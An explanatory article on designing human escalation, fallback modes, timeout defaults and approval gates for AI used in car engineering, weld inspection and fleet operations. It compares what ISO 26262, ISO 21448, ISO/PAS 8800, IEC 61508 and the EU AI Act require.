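# Human escalation and fallback design for automotive AI in engineering, factories and fleet operations

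## Automated decisions off the road and the two ways they fail

Human escalation and fallback design determines when an automated system should pass a decision to a person, and what should happen when the system is down, is wrong, or gets no reply. In the car industry, this applies to much more than driving. Carmakers, suppliers and fleet operators use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft safety analyses, write code, inspect parts, guide robots, schedule repairs and support driverless vehicles from control rooms. Most of these systems are backed by a person, but whether that person can help depends on choices designers make long before that help is needed.

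### An uncertain weld

A robot makes a spot weld by clamping sheets of metal between two electrodes and passing a current through them until they fuse. At its Neckarsulm plant in Germany, Audi uses AI to analyse about 1.5 million such welds on 300 cars each shift. Staff used to test samples by hand with ultrasound. Now they can concentrate on the welds that the software marks as possible anomalies.

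Factories cannot cut open every weld to check it, so they rely on indirect evidence. The most informative kind is the dynamic resistance curve, a record of the electrical resistance across the joint while the current flows. *An Adaptive Multivariate Functional Control Chart* (2025), a statistical study with data from car-body welding, uses this curve, with one reading per millisecond, as an inexpensive proxy for weld quality. A marked drop in resistance usually means that molten metal has escaped from the joint because the current was too high or the clamping too weak. However, *Functional Mixture Regression Control Chart* (2024) reports that ultrasound checks on a very small percentage of car bodies suggest that many welds with this drop are not defective.

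Suppose the curve for one weld drops halfway through and the model's score lands between a clear pass and a clear fail. At three hundred cars per eight-hour shift, the line produces one body every 96 seconds. Siemens, an automation supplier to the carmaker, gives a shorter cycle of 60 seconds in its account of weld inspection there. Who decides about this weld, and what does the line do in the meantime? It could stop until an inspector arrives, divert the body to a side bay, or let the body continue with an electronic tag so that somebody tests the joint later. The right choice may depend on the joint, since a weld near a seat-belt anchor matters more than one on a bracket. If nobody has chosen in advance, the line follows its control program's default, which is probably to carry on.

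### Three settings and the time they allow

In the engineering office, where time is plentiful, AI drafts parts of a hazard analysis, writes code for a vehicle's control units, or compares a design with its requirements. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that veteran engineers at Ford run mandatory weekly design reviews to find weaknesses before a drawing reaches the factory. If a drafting tool breaks down for an afternoon, the engineers lose only that time, but a missed hazard is far more serious because it can end up in every car built from the design.

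Factory decisions are made much faster. Volkswagen Group describes a body shop at Neckarsulm in which a central computing platform coordinates about 100 robots with millisecond precision. The platform runs conventional control logic that was moved out of local hardware, but any AI that corrects a robot's path has to meet the same timing. Inspection allows more time. Rogelberg describes Ford's camera system, which checks hose and electrical connections in 33 plants and alerts an operator before the component moves down the line. The monitoring that Audi has piloted in its paint shop is slower still. Software looks for anomalies in the coating process and informs experts, who then have to work out the cause.

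Fleet operations involve both urgent decisions and ones that can wait. A driverless car stopped behind a parked lorry may request remote assistance, in which a person in a control room gives advice or approval while the car keeps doing the driving. Traffic is building up behind the car, so a useful reply has to come within seconds or a few minutes. Maintenance can usually wait for hours or days. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich, 2025) describes a Microsoft product for industrial equipment that detects unusual vibration, creates a work order, books a technician and orders the parts with no human involvement. The same approach suits a fleet of vans.

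The times below are orders of magnitude, and a particular plant or fleet will differ.

| Setting | Typical AI decision | Time before the answer loses its value |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering office | Propose hazards and ratings for a safety analysis | Days, until the next design review |
| Engineering office | Draft code for a control unit | Hours to days, until code review |
| Factory | Correct a robot's path | Milliseconds |
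| Factory | Pass or reject a weld | About a minute |
| Factory | Flag an anomaly in a paint process | Minutes to hours |
| Fleet operations | Request advice on passing an obstruction | Seconds to minutes |
| Fleet operations | Book a vehicle in for repair | Hours to days |
| Fleet operations | Send a software update to the next group of vehicles | Hours to days |

A person can take part in most of these decisions as they happen, but not in a robot's path correction. For that, engineers have to apply human judgement earlier, through the limits they build into the cell.

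### No answer and a wrong answer

An automated service can fail by being unavailable, so that its answer comes too late to use or not at all. It can also fail by giving an unsafe output, which arrives on time but would cause harm if a person or machine acted on it. If the server at the welding station crashes, the result field stays empty. But if the model misclassifies the curve from a bad weld, the field shows "pass" and the screen looks exactly as it does for a good weld.

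The controller needs only a timer, and no knowledge of welding, to detect the empty field. If no result arrives within, say, two seconds, it raises a fault. It should treat a late result as missing and discard it, because a path correction that arrives after the robot has moved on is useless and possibly dangerous. Detecting a false "pass" requires another source of knowledge about the weld, such as a second measurement, a rule about plausible values, an inspector or a later test.

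Checking one source against another can miss an error that both share. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary volume of the industry's main functional safety standard, gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors. If they differ by 5 °C or more, the system treats the difference as a fault and switches to a safe state. But if a single cause makes both sensors read 100 °C when the true temperature is 120 °C, the difference is zero, so the system detects no fault and carries on with the wrong temperature. If only one sensor had been off by 20 °C, the comparison would have caught it.

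Learned models work well only on data similar to their training data, and a good production line yields few defects to train on, as *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) points out in a study of printing faults on electric shavers. Conditions also change. Welding electrodes wear, for instance, and *Functional Mixture Regression Control Chart* shows the wear as lower resistance in the early part of the curve. A model trained without data from worn electrodes will still score each weld, possibly with high confidence.

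It also matters whether a person or a machine acts on the output. A system at the Neckarsulm plant detects weld splatter, small drops of stray metal, and marks it with light. Workers used to grind the drops off, and a worker who saw the light fall on clean metal could presumably ignore it. Volkswagen Group reports that a robot arm now does the grinding. The detection may be no less accurate than before, but a false mark now leads directly to grinding.

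Two cases from outside the weld shop show how long faults in an automated system can go unnoticed. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt automated systems, notes that the malware was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Otherwise, the tampering might have stayed hidden until the plant needed those controllers. Ford's case is milder and less clear-cut. In Mint's *Ford says AI failed to match human expertise, rehires 350 engineers*, Charles Poon, the company's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, conceded that it had "mistakenly" expected that feeding design requirements into AI would produce good products. The tools were running, but their output lacked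 the experience of engineers who had already left. Neither press account ties a particular recall to an AI tool, so the episode is evidence of misplaced trust but not of measured harm.

The two failures need different remedies. When a service is unavailable, something else has to do its job or the line has to run without it. Retrying or switching to a backup server is often enough. Those measures don't protect against an unsafe output, because a second copy of the same model gives the same wrong answer and no alarm triggers the switch to a backup. Protection against unsafe outputs requires independent checks, limits on what the output can trigger, and a way to undo the result.

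Designers can also turn some unsafe outputs into missing ones through selective prediction, an approach with roots in the 1950s. The model withholds its answer when its estimated uncertainty exceeds a tolerance that the user has set. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes three ways to handle such a case: send it to a human expert, send it to a more powerful model, or collect more data. Withholding an unsafe answer is better than giving it because people can see that an answer is missing, but this catches only errors that come with high uncertainty, so confident mistakes still get through. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), which routes doubtful surface defects to reviewers, notes that such routing does not make the classifier itself robust.

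### Escalation, fallback and the states between

Escalation means passing a decision from an automated system to a person with the authority to make it. Designs tend to leave this authority vague. If an operator can see a doubtful weld on a screen but has no authority to hold the car body, the operator has only been notified, and the system still makes the decision. Sending the case to a larger model is not escalation either, because the decision does not pass to a person.

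A fallback is what takes over when the automated system is unavailable or can't be trusted. If the weld model goes down, inspectors might go back to testing samples with ultrasound. The inspectors are slower than the software, so the line might run at half speed so they can keep up. Continuing to operate with reduced function, speed or scope after a failure is called a degraded mode.

A safe state is a condition of a machine or process in which the risk is acceptably low. The process industry's standard, as quoted in a Schneider Electric glossary, defines it as the "State of the process when safety is achieved". Neither definition requires switching the machine or process off. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous car that has developed a fault. The car should pull over to the roadside, which takes working steering and brakes,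 rather than cut its controls wherever it is.

The timeout default is the action the system takes when no person answers in time. At the welding station, the system might send the body to the side bay if no inspector has replied after 40 seconds. With the opposite default, the body goes through as if an inspector had approved it. That may be acceptable for a bracket that somebody will test later, but a manager should choose it knowingly.

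### Approver, supervisor, auditor

"Human in the loop" covers several different jobs. An approver must agree before each action. A supervisor watches the system act by itself and can intervene. An auditor examines a sample of decisions afterwards.

Wulf and colleagues found the approver's and the supervisor's jobs in the service software of large vendors. In one product, the AI drafts a reply to a customer and a person must release it. In another, supervisors follow live conversations and take one over when they think it necessary. The researchers rate the approver's workload as the highest per item, since every output needs scrutiny. They also see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, in supervisors of very reliable systems. Their evidence is vendors' public material from spring 2025, which shows how the products are meant to work but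 little about how well people perform in these jobs. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* describes the same bias in approvers, who may stop looking closely after hundreds of correct recommendations and approve new ones as a formality.

Auditing is the oldest of these jobs on a production line. Ultrasound tests on a small share of car bodies are audits, and they showed that many suspicious-looking welds are not defective. An auditor will rarely catch a particular bad weld, but can discover that the model has been wrong about a whole class of welds. Job titles are a poor guide to who does which job. Ford calls its veteran engineers "internal auditors", but they review designs before release, so they are closer to approvers.

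When an approver is absent, work stops. When a supervisor is absent, work continues unwatched and probably looks normal. When an auditor is absent, nothing changes that day, but errors accumulate until the auditor returns. A plant that employs only approvers is therefore vulnerable to absence, while in a plant that employs only auditors, some bad parts will leave the building before anyone knows. A system that otherwise runs alone can also escalate doubtful cases. The person who receives a doubtful weld then has an approver's power over that weld only.

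### A stop that causes a fall, and a call that nobody can answer

Industrial safety practice developed around machines that become harmless when they lose power. When a protective stop cuts the current to a fixed robot arm, for example, the arm comes to a standstill. A walking humanoid robot, however, stays upright only because its controller keeps correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall, perhaps onto the person the stop was supposed to protect. Its safe state is a balanced stand under active control. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this mismatch the fail-passive gap and finds no certified way yet to close it. One difficulty is that the balanced stand depends on the robot's control policy, which may be what has failed.

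Calling a technician does not help this robot, because it would fall in about a second, before anyone had read the alert. The technician's usual tool, the emergency stop, would also make it fall. The robot needs a fallback that works without people, such as a simpler controller that can hold the stance or lower the body to the ground. *The Law of Stop* explains that chemical plants have long faced a slower version of this problem, because their operators must shut equipment down in a fixed order.

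Escalation to a person can fail even when there is time for it. One virtual assistant in the study by Wulf and colleagues hands a conversation to a human agent when its confidence falls below about 60 percent, "provided that an agent is available". Manufacturing Today describes the opposite arrangement, in which an AI system works through the night but every recommendation needs a signature, so by morning there is a long queue and none have been carried out.

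At Neckarsulm, even a low rate of doubtful cases could make a present and willing inspector unavailable. If the model were unsure about one weld in 10,000, the plant's 1.5 million welds per shift would produce 150 doubtful cases, or one about every three minutes. At one in 1,000, a case would arrive every 19 seconds. A single inspector walking between bodies with an ultrasound probe could not keep up, and most of the doubtful welds would be handled by the timeout default.

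## What safety standards and law require when a service is lost or automation is unsafe

The requirements depend largely on where the AI runs. The industry's best-known safety standards cover systems inside vehicles, so they do not cover a model that inspects welds in the factory. No general rule requires a carmaker to decide in advance what happens to a doubtful weld.

### Where the vehicle standards stop

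The industry's main document on AI safety is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard, and it already lists this one for revision. The document applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. It does not cover the development of AI outside the vehicle, and it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods.

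The ISO document excludes tools that use AI, such as an assistant that drafts a hazard analysis. Clause 15, listed in ISO's official preview, deals with confidence in AI development frameworks and tools, but these are the programs engineers use to build and train a model for the car. The document also doesn't cover hazard analysis itself, leaving it to vehicle-level engineering under other standards.

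ISO/PAS 8800 covers a vehicle's interactions with AI outside the vehicle. If a roadside camera system reports a pedestrian to a car, the car's designers have to consider what a wrong report would do. The document sets no rules for the camera system's developers, but ISO suggests that they follow the guidance for their field, or use ISO/PAS 8800 as a reference if there is none.

In the engineering office, an AI drafting tool falls under ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard, but only through tool confidence levels. These rate whether an error by the tool could get into the product and how likely someone is to catch it. In the plant, ISO 26262 doesn't cover a cracked weld or the software that missed it, because neither is an electrical or electronic system in the car. In a fleet's control room, national rules on remote operation cover the operator's software and workload, if the country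 has such rules.

The documents also differ in how binding they are. The European Union's AI Act is law. ISO and IEC standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and their requirements bind a company only through a contract, a regulator or the company's own claim to conform. Carmakers commonly write ISO 26262 into their contracts with suppliers. ISO and IEC technical reports contain only guidance.

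### When a component fails

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. Engineers start with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which identifies hazardous events and rates each one. The rating is either an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, which sets how strict development must be, or QM, which means no ASIL applies. Engineers then write a safety goal for each event with an ASIL, such as preventing the steering from turning the wheels by itself. The design must include a way to detect faults that could violate this goal and bring the system to a safe state, which can be normal or reduced operation as well as off.

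The reaction has to be fast enough. The fault tolerant time interval is the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The design must satisfy

detection time + reaction time < fault tolerant time interval.

Suppose a faulty steering motor could pull a car out of its lane within 100 milliseconds. If a monitor takes 40 milliseconds to detect the fault and 30 to cut the motor's power, the car is safe with 30 milliseconds to spare. No driver could react within 100 milliseconds, so the response has to be automatic.

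The driver still needs to know that the steering has become heavier, so ISO 26262 requires a warning and degradation strategy, which specifies how the vehicle alerts the driver to the reduced function and how it provides what remains. If a system can't reach a safe state quickly enough, the designers must specify an emergency operation, a temporary mode that keeps the risk acceptable until the vehicle reaches its safe state. For example, a backup battery that can power the steering for two minutes is sufficient if the car needs 40 seconds to reach the hard shoulder, but it may not be in a long tunnel without one.

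If a safety concept depends on an action by the driver or anyone else, ISO 26262 also requires the designers to specify that action and the controls the person will have for it. This requirement would suit a factory well. "The inspector will deal with doubtful welds" would be too vague. The designers would have to state that the inspector holds back the car body, and provide a button for doing so.

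### When losing the function is the hazard

Switching off the motor is an acceptable response to a fault in conventional power steering because a mechanical link still connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. A steer-by-wire car has no such link, so if its steering system detects a fault and shuts down, the driver can no longer steer and the shutdown itself can cause an accident.

ISO 26262 treats the loss of a function such as steering as a question of safety-related availability. Part 10 of the 2018 edition gives guidance on this but adds no requirements. However, the safety goal itself is a requirement, so if losing the steering would violate it, the design must keep the steering working after a fault. Engineers usually add a second channel with its own power supply. They may also accept reduced assistance or limit the car's speed, so that a further failure would do less harm. Once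 the first channel has failed, the car has no backup, so it should drive to a safe place or a workshop rather than stay in use for weeks. The two channels also need to be independent, because if both draw on one battery, a flat battery disables both.

The same reasoning about safety-related availability applies outside the car, although the standard does not cover those uses. Losing the service is a safety problem for a walking humanoid robot but not for an AI drafting assistant. For the weld model, it depends on the timeout default. If the line holds every body that has no result, an outage only reduces production, but if it lets bodies through, untested welds reach customers.

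### When nothing has broken

ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise because a function's specification or performance is insufficient. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to recognise a pedestrian carrying a large mirror. The standard also covers misuse that designers could reasonably foresee.

Its central idea is to sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an odd reflection, that turn a limitation into dangerous behaviour. They reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and test for unknown ones. Where the risk is too high, they can improve the sensors or the algorithm, restrict where the function operates, or hand authority back to the driver. They also have to watch for new hazards after the vehicle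 goes on sale.

The distinction between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 only loosely matches the one between an unavailable service and an unsafe output. A damaged memory chip can produce a plausible wrong answer, which is a fault under ISO 26262 even though the output arrives on time. ISO 21448 covers wrong answers from healthy hardware and correctly written code. These are probably more troublesome for a learned model, because hardware diagnostics won't detect them.

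ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on the vehicle using sensors and algorithms to gain a proper awareness of its situation. It therefore does not cover an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its own performance, but according to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800 does. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 to AI systems that malfunction and ISO 21448 to AI systems that are functionally insufficient.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers build an assurance argument, a structured case with evidence that the risk in their particular project is acceptable. The standard does not list measures that would make any AI system safe enough, because ISO considers such a list impossible given the range of applications and the speed of change. Clause 14 covers the work after launch, which includes periodically re-evaluating the argument, collecting field data, and retraining and re-approving models. A plant has no duty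 to do any of this for its weld model, but that model also faces changing conditions after launch, as electrodes wear and the curves change.

### Safety functions in the plant

IEC 61508 is the general standard, in any industry, for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. These functions include shutting down a paint oven when solvent vapour builds up, or keeping a robot below a set speed while a worker stands beside it. In a robot cell, more specific machinery standards usually apply instead, but most of their concepts come from IEC 61508.

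An oven's emergency shutdown may go unused for years, while a robot's speed limit has to work all the time. IEC 61508 classifies a function as low-demand if the plant needs it no more than once a year, and rates it by the average probability that it fails when needed. It rates functions in high demand or continuous use by their dangerous failures per hour. Each safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, has a target range for each measure.

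| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A fault in an idle function can stay hidden until somebody tests it. If hidden dangerous faults occur at a rate of λ per hour and technicians test the function every T hours, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so the average probability that a single channel fails when needed is about λT/2. With two such faults per million hours and a yearly test (every 8,760 hours), this probability is about 0.009, within the band for SIL 2. Monthly tests reduce it to about 0.0007, within SIL 3. In continuous use, the same hardware has 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is only SIL 1, and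 frequent tests hardly help because a failure causes harm at once.

These figures cover random hardware failures. They don't show how often a model is wrong, and a claim to a SIL also depends on the system's architecture and on how carefully its makers developed it. The software volume of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 rates artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards.

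When a system detects a dangerous fault in itself, the required response depends on whether it has a spare channel. If it does, the plant may isolate the faulty part and keep running during repairs, but only for the repair time that the designers assumed. If it doesn't, a high-demand or continuous function must bring the equipment to a safe state, while a low-demand function may wait for repair if other measures keep the plant safe until then. These rules can be applied to degraded mode, and they include a repair deadline, which many informal workarounds lack.

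The low-demand calculation is also useful for assessing people, although the standard does not apply it to them. An inspector who receives one call a year is a protective function that is mostly idle. If the inspector misses one call in 20, the probability of failure is 0.05 even without counting wrong answers, which is no better than SIL 1. IEC 61508 accepts that a person can be part of a safety-related system, but it does not cover human factors in detail.

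### AI inside, around and behind a safety function

ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, connects AI to this older framework. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. A vision system that stops a robot when it detects a person is an example of the first. A conventional light curtain around an AI-guided robot is an example of the second, and is much easier to justify because the curtain works whether or not the AI is right.

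TR 5469 also sorts uses of AI into levels. Level A is AI within the safety system, B is AI used only in developing it, C is AI outside the safety function that can still affect it, and D is AI kept separate enough to have no effect on it. ISO maps ISO/PAS 8800 to levels A and C, which leaves out level B, where AI drafting tools belong. A second scale classifies the technology, from Class I, which existing safety standards can handle, to Class III, for which no known set of methods is sufficient.

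ISO and IEC are turning this guidance into a three-part technical specification, TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements and would cover AI-based engineering tools. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the German standards body's project list, lists the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions as part of its scope. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the proposal for Part 2, describes guidance on the same subjects.

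The specification was still being drafted in spring 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will give examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The British standards catalogue lists ISO/IEC's TR 5469 as current. A committee draft can change before publication, including any annex on AI-based software tools, so an engineering office should not base a tool's approval on it. For now, the office has to use the tool confidence levels in ISO 26262.

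### What the EU AI Act requires of people

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its provisions have applied in stages since February 2025. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it at work.

Article 14 is mainly about design. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk system must allow people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, and they must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

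- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The wording of the last point excludes a stop that is itself dangerous, such as an emergency stop that makes a humanoid robot fall. For software that assigns shifts, a suitable safe state might be the last rota that a manager approved. The point about automation bias is weaker, because awareness alone is unlikely to keep an approver attentive.

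The deployer's central duty, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A dispatcher who can see a bad decision but lacks the authority to reverse it would not meet this standard. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, employers must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

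Another duty in Article 26 can cause an outage. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. A haulier that suspends its scheduling software still has to send out lorries. The Act does not require a replacement, so the haulier has to arrange one in advance.

Neither article sets a response time, a number of staff or a timeout default, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The Act's robustness provisions mention backup and fail-safe plans only as one possible way to achieve robustness. The Act therefore gives the overseer powers over a system that is running but may be wrong, and provides much less for cases where the system stops responding or the overseer is away.

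### Which uses outside the vehicle count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act because Annex III lists its use, or because it is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU product laws and needs a third-party assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes the Annex III list as exhaustive. The list includes some uses of AI in employment and critical infrastructure, but not vehicle engineering or quality inspection.

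Adding a human approver does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because the draft classifies systems by their intended purpose, which human approval does not change. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the AI's task is minor, such as a narrow procedural step. A technical fallback can count for more, because whether AI is a safety component of critical infrastructure depends partly on whether a backup system could prevent the harm. This distinction seems sensible, since a backup system can stop an accident that human approval might not.

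The examples are less consistent. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists a system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk, even though it is an additional safeguard and the bridge can operate without it. It excludes predictive maintenance of road infrastructure because that is only one precaution among several. Yet the draft guidelines also list detecting necessary maintenance as a possible safety function if skipping the work could directly lead to harm. A company whose system is close to this line should probably document which other safeguards exist and test whether they work without the AI.

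According to the European Commission, AI in road traffic is high-risk only if a road authority or transport-system operator uses it and a member state has designated that organisation as critical. AI used in the control room of an ordinary van fleet would not meet these conditions.

Fleet operators are most likely to encounter the employment category. The examples in the European Commission's *Employment* list include a logistics scheduler that gives the best shifts to the highest-ranked workers and a ride-hailing platform that adjusts drivers' pay. The category also covers self-employed drivers, according to *Employment Spotlight* by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald.

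The table below applies these rules to common cases. The entries marked "probably" are inferences from the text, not rulings by an authority.

| Use outside the vehicle | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a hazard analysis or code | Probably not high-risk | Annex III does not list it |
| Inspecting welds | Probably not high-risk | The software is not part of the car, and Annex III does not list it |
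| Safety component of a factory robot | Can be high-risk | Machinery law will set the duties |
| Assigning shifts according to workers' past behaviour | High-risk | Employment use in Annex III |
| Setting drivers' pay from ratings and trip times | High-risk | Employment use in Annex III |
| Tracking parcels and reporting errors to staff | Not high-risk | It supports workers and does not evaluate them |
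| Adjusting traffic lights | High-risk for designated critical operators | Infrastructure use in Annex III |
| Predicting repairs for a van fleet | Probably not high-risk | A van fleet is not listed infrastructure |

The Act probably imposes no oversight duty on weld-inspection software, even though a missed bad weld at a seat-belt anchor could injure a passenger years later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of quality control from the definition of a safety component. The exclusion doesn't apply to AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, but a safety component must still be part of a regulated product, and the inspection software stays in the plant.

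Robots are regulated differently because the amendment moved machinery to the part of the Act where product-specific law takes over. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's design requirements, including Article 14. The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26, so the duty to assign competent overseers would not apply to plants through these rules. AI in road vehicles already falls under the same part of the Act.

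### When the duties begin

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 is binding. Both will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses, such as shift assignment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under the product laws that the Act still covers directly.

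The high-risk rules apply to a type and model that a provider put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A haulier that buys an established scheduler in 2027 may therefore operate it for years without these duties. Whether retraining the scheduler counts as a significant change is likely to be disputed. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply for systems intended for their use.

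The Act's AI literacy duty has applied since February 2025 and covers every AI system in the plant or office. The July amendment softened it, so providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This may be the only part of the Act that concerns how a weld inspector or an engineer with a drafting tool is prepared for the job.

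### The documents compared

| Document and force | Scope | When the service is lost | When the output is unsafe | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (requirements; Part 10 is guidance) | Electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles | Reach a safe state in time, with emergency operation if needed; keep the function available if its loss is the hazard | Detect and control wrong outputs that come from faults | Specify any action that safety depends on, and provide the controls for it |
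| ISO 21448 (requirements and guidance) | Vehicle functions that depend on awareness of the situation | Outside its main subject | Find triggering conditions, then improve or restrict the function | Consider foreseeable misuse and handover to the driver |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (requirements and guidance) | AI in series-production road vehicles | Extends ISO 26262 to AI malfunctions | Extends ISO 21448 to AI insufficiencies; Clause 14 covers measures in operation | Clause 14.6.3 covers safe-operation guidance and misuse |
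| IEC 61508 (Parts 1 to 4 are requirements) | Electrical, electronic and programmable safety functions in any industry | Reach a safe state, or repair within a set time while other protection remains | Prevent and control dangerous failures; no method for judging a learned model | A person can be part of the system, but human factors get little detail |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (guidance) | AI in, around or used to develop safety functions | No requirement; describes redundant architectures | No requirement; describes conventional safety functions around AI | No staffing requirement |
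| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (draft) | The same three uses of AI, with requirements in Part 1 | Not final | Not final | Not final |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (law, not yet applicable) | Design of high-risk AI systems | No continuity duty; a stop must leave the system in a safe state | People must be able to override, reverse or stop it | Overseers must be able to understand the system and stay aware of automation bias |
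| EU AI Act, Article 26 (law, not yet applicable) | Use of high-risk AI systems at work | No replacement required, even after a mandatory suspension | Suspend use if the system may present a risk, and notify the provider or distributor and the authorities | Overseers need competence, training, authority and support |

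## Deciding which cases go to a person

Neither the vehicle standards nor the AI Act specifies which welds an inspector should see, so a plant's engineers have to decide. They can first assign each type of decision to a mode, which sets what the system may do without a person. They can then set triggers that move individual cases to a stricter mode when something about them looks wrong.

### Four modes

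To choose a mode, engineers need to know how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could undo it, how much time there is to decide, and how likely a later check is to catch the mistake. They can easily overrate the later check. For example, a water test at the end of the line will find a gap in the sealant but not a weak weld.

Engineers should decide whether a person must approve each action, rather than setting one rule for the whole system. If the weld model wrongly holds back a good car body, an inspector can release it a few minutes later, but if it passes a bad one, the next stations may cover the joint with trim before anybody notices. The model can therefore hold bodies without approval but still need approval to pass some of them.

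The examples in this table are invented.

| Mode | What happens | Where it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | The system acts and keeps a record | Errors do little harm, or there is no time to ask | A sealing robot corrects its path by up to 2 mm |
| Act and notify | The system acts and tells a person who can reverse the action | Errors are reversible if somebody hears of them soon | Software quarantines a pallet of brake hoses and alerts a quality engineer |
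| Ask first | The system prepares an action and waits for approval | Errors are costly or hard to undo, and there is time to ask | A fleet system proposes sending a software update to the next 500 vans |
| Person decides | The system supplies information and a person makes the decision | Errors are severe and irreversible, and no later check is likely to catch them | A quality director decides whether to recall cars built while the weld model was faulty |

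In both of the last two modes, a person makes the final decision. A fleet manager can approve a proposed update with one click, which risks automation bias. A quality director who receives build dates, weld records and test results, but no recommendation, has to reach a conclusion from the evidence. That takes longer, so it suits decisions that are both rare and serious.

Some actions are dangerous enough to need a person's approval but happen too fast to wait for it. A robot's path correction can be one of these. Engineers then have to limit the action until the robot can safely take it alone, for example by capping the correction at 2 mm and having a conventional safety function protect workers. If they can't limit it enough, the AI should not have the task.

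Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, sort the actions of an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) into three tiers. The agent may take some actions without review, may only propose others, and may never take the rest. In their hospital example, the agent compares medication lists by itself, drafts discharge instructions for a clinician, and never signs the discharge order. A plant benefits from dividing the unreviewed actions into those that need no report and those that someone must hear about within the hour, because many are harmless if reported that soon. There is little evidence on which scheme works best. Arora and colleagues consulted two senior practitioners and worked through two examples, and leave testing on real systems to later work.

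### Approval gates

An approval gate is the point in the software where an action waits for approval. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how agents are built, developers can set the level of autonomy separately for each task and tool.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate that checks an action against a list of forbidden actions, then against a list of permitted ones, and sends whatever is left to a person. For example, an agent that books repairs for a van fleet might have a deny rule against lengthening any brake-inspection interval and an allow rule for bookings under 300 euros. A 900-euro gearbox repair matches neither rule, so the fleet manager has to approve it. The gate must check the forbidden list first, because otherwise it would allow a cheap booking that also postponed a brake inspection.

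The gate's lists also control how many requests people receive. People who get too many start approving them reflexively, which Huang and Zhou call approval fatigue, but sending too few allows irreversible damage. To balance these risks, Huang and Zhou sort actions by reversibility and impact, and they warn that a very fine classification becomes a burden to maintain.

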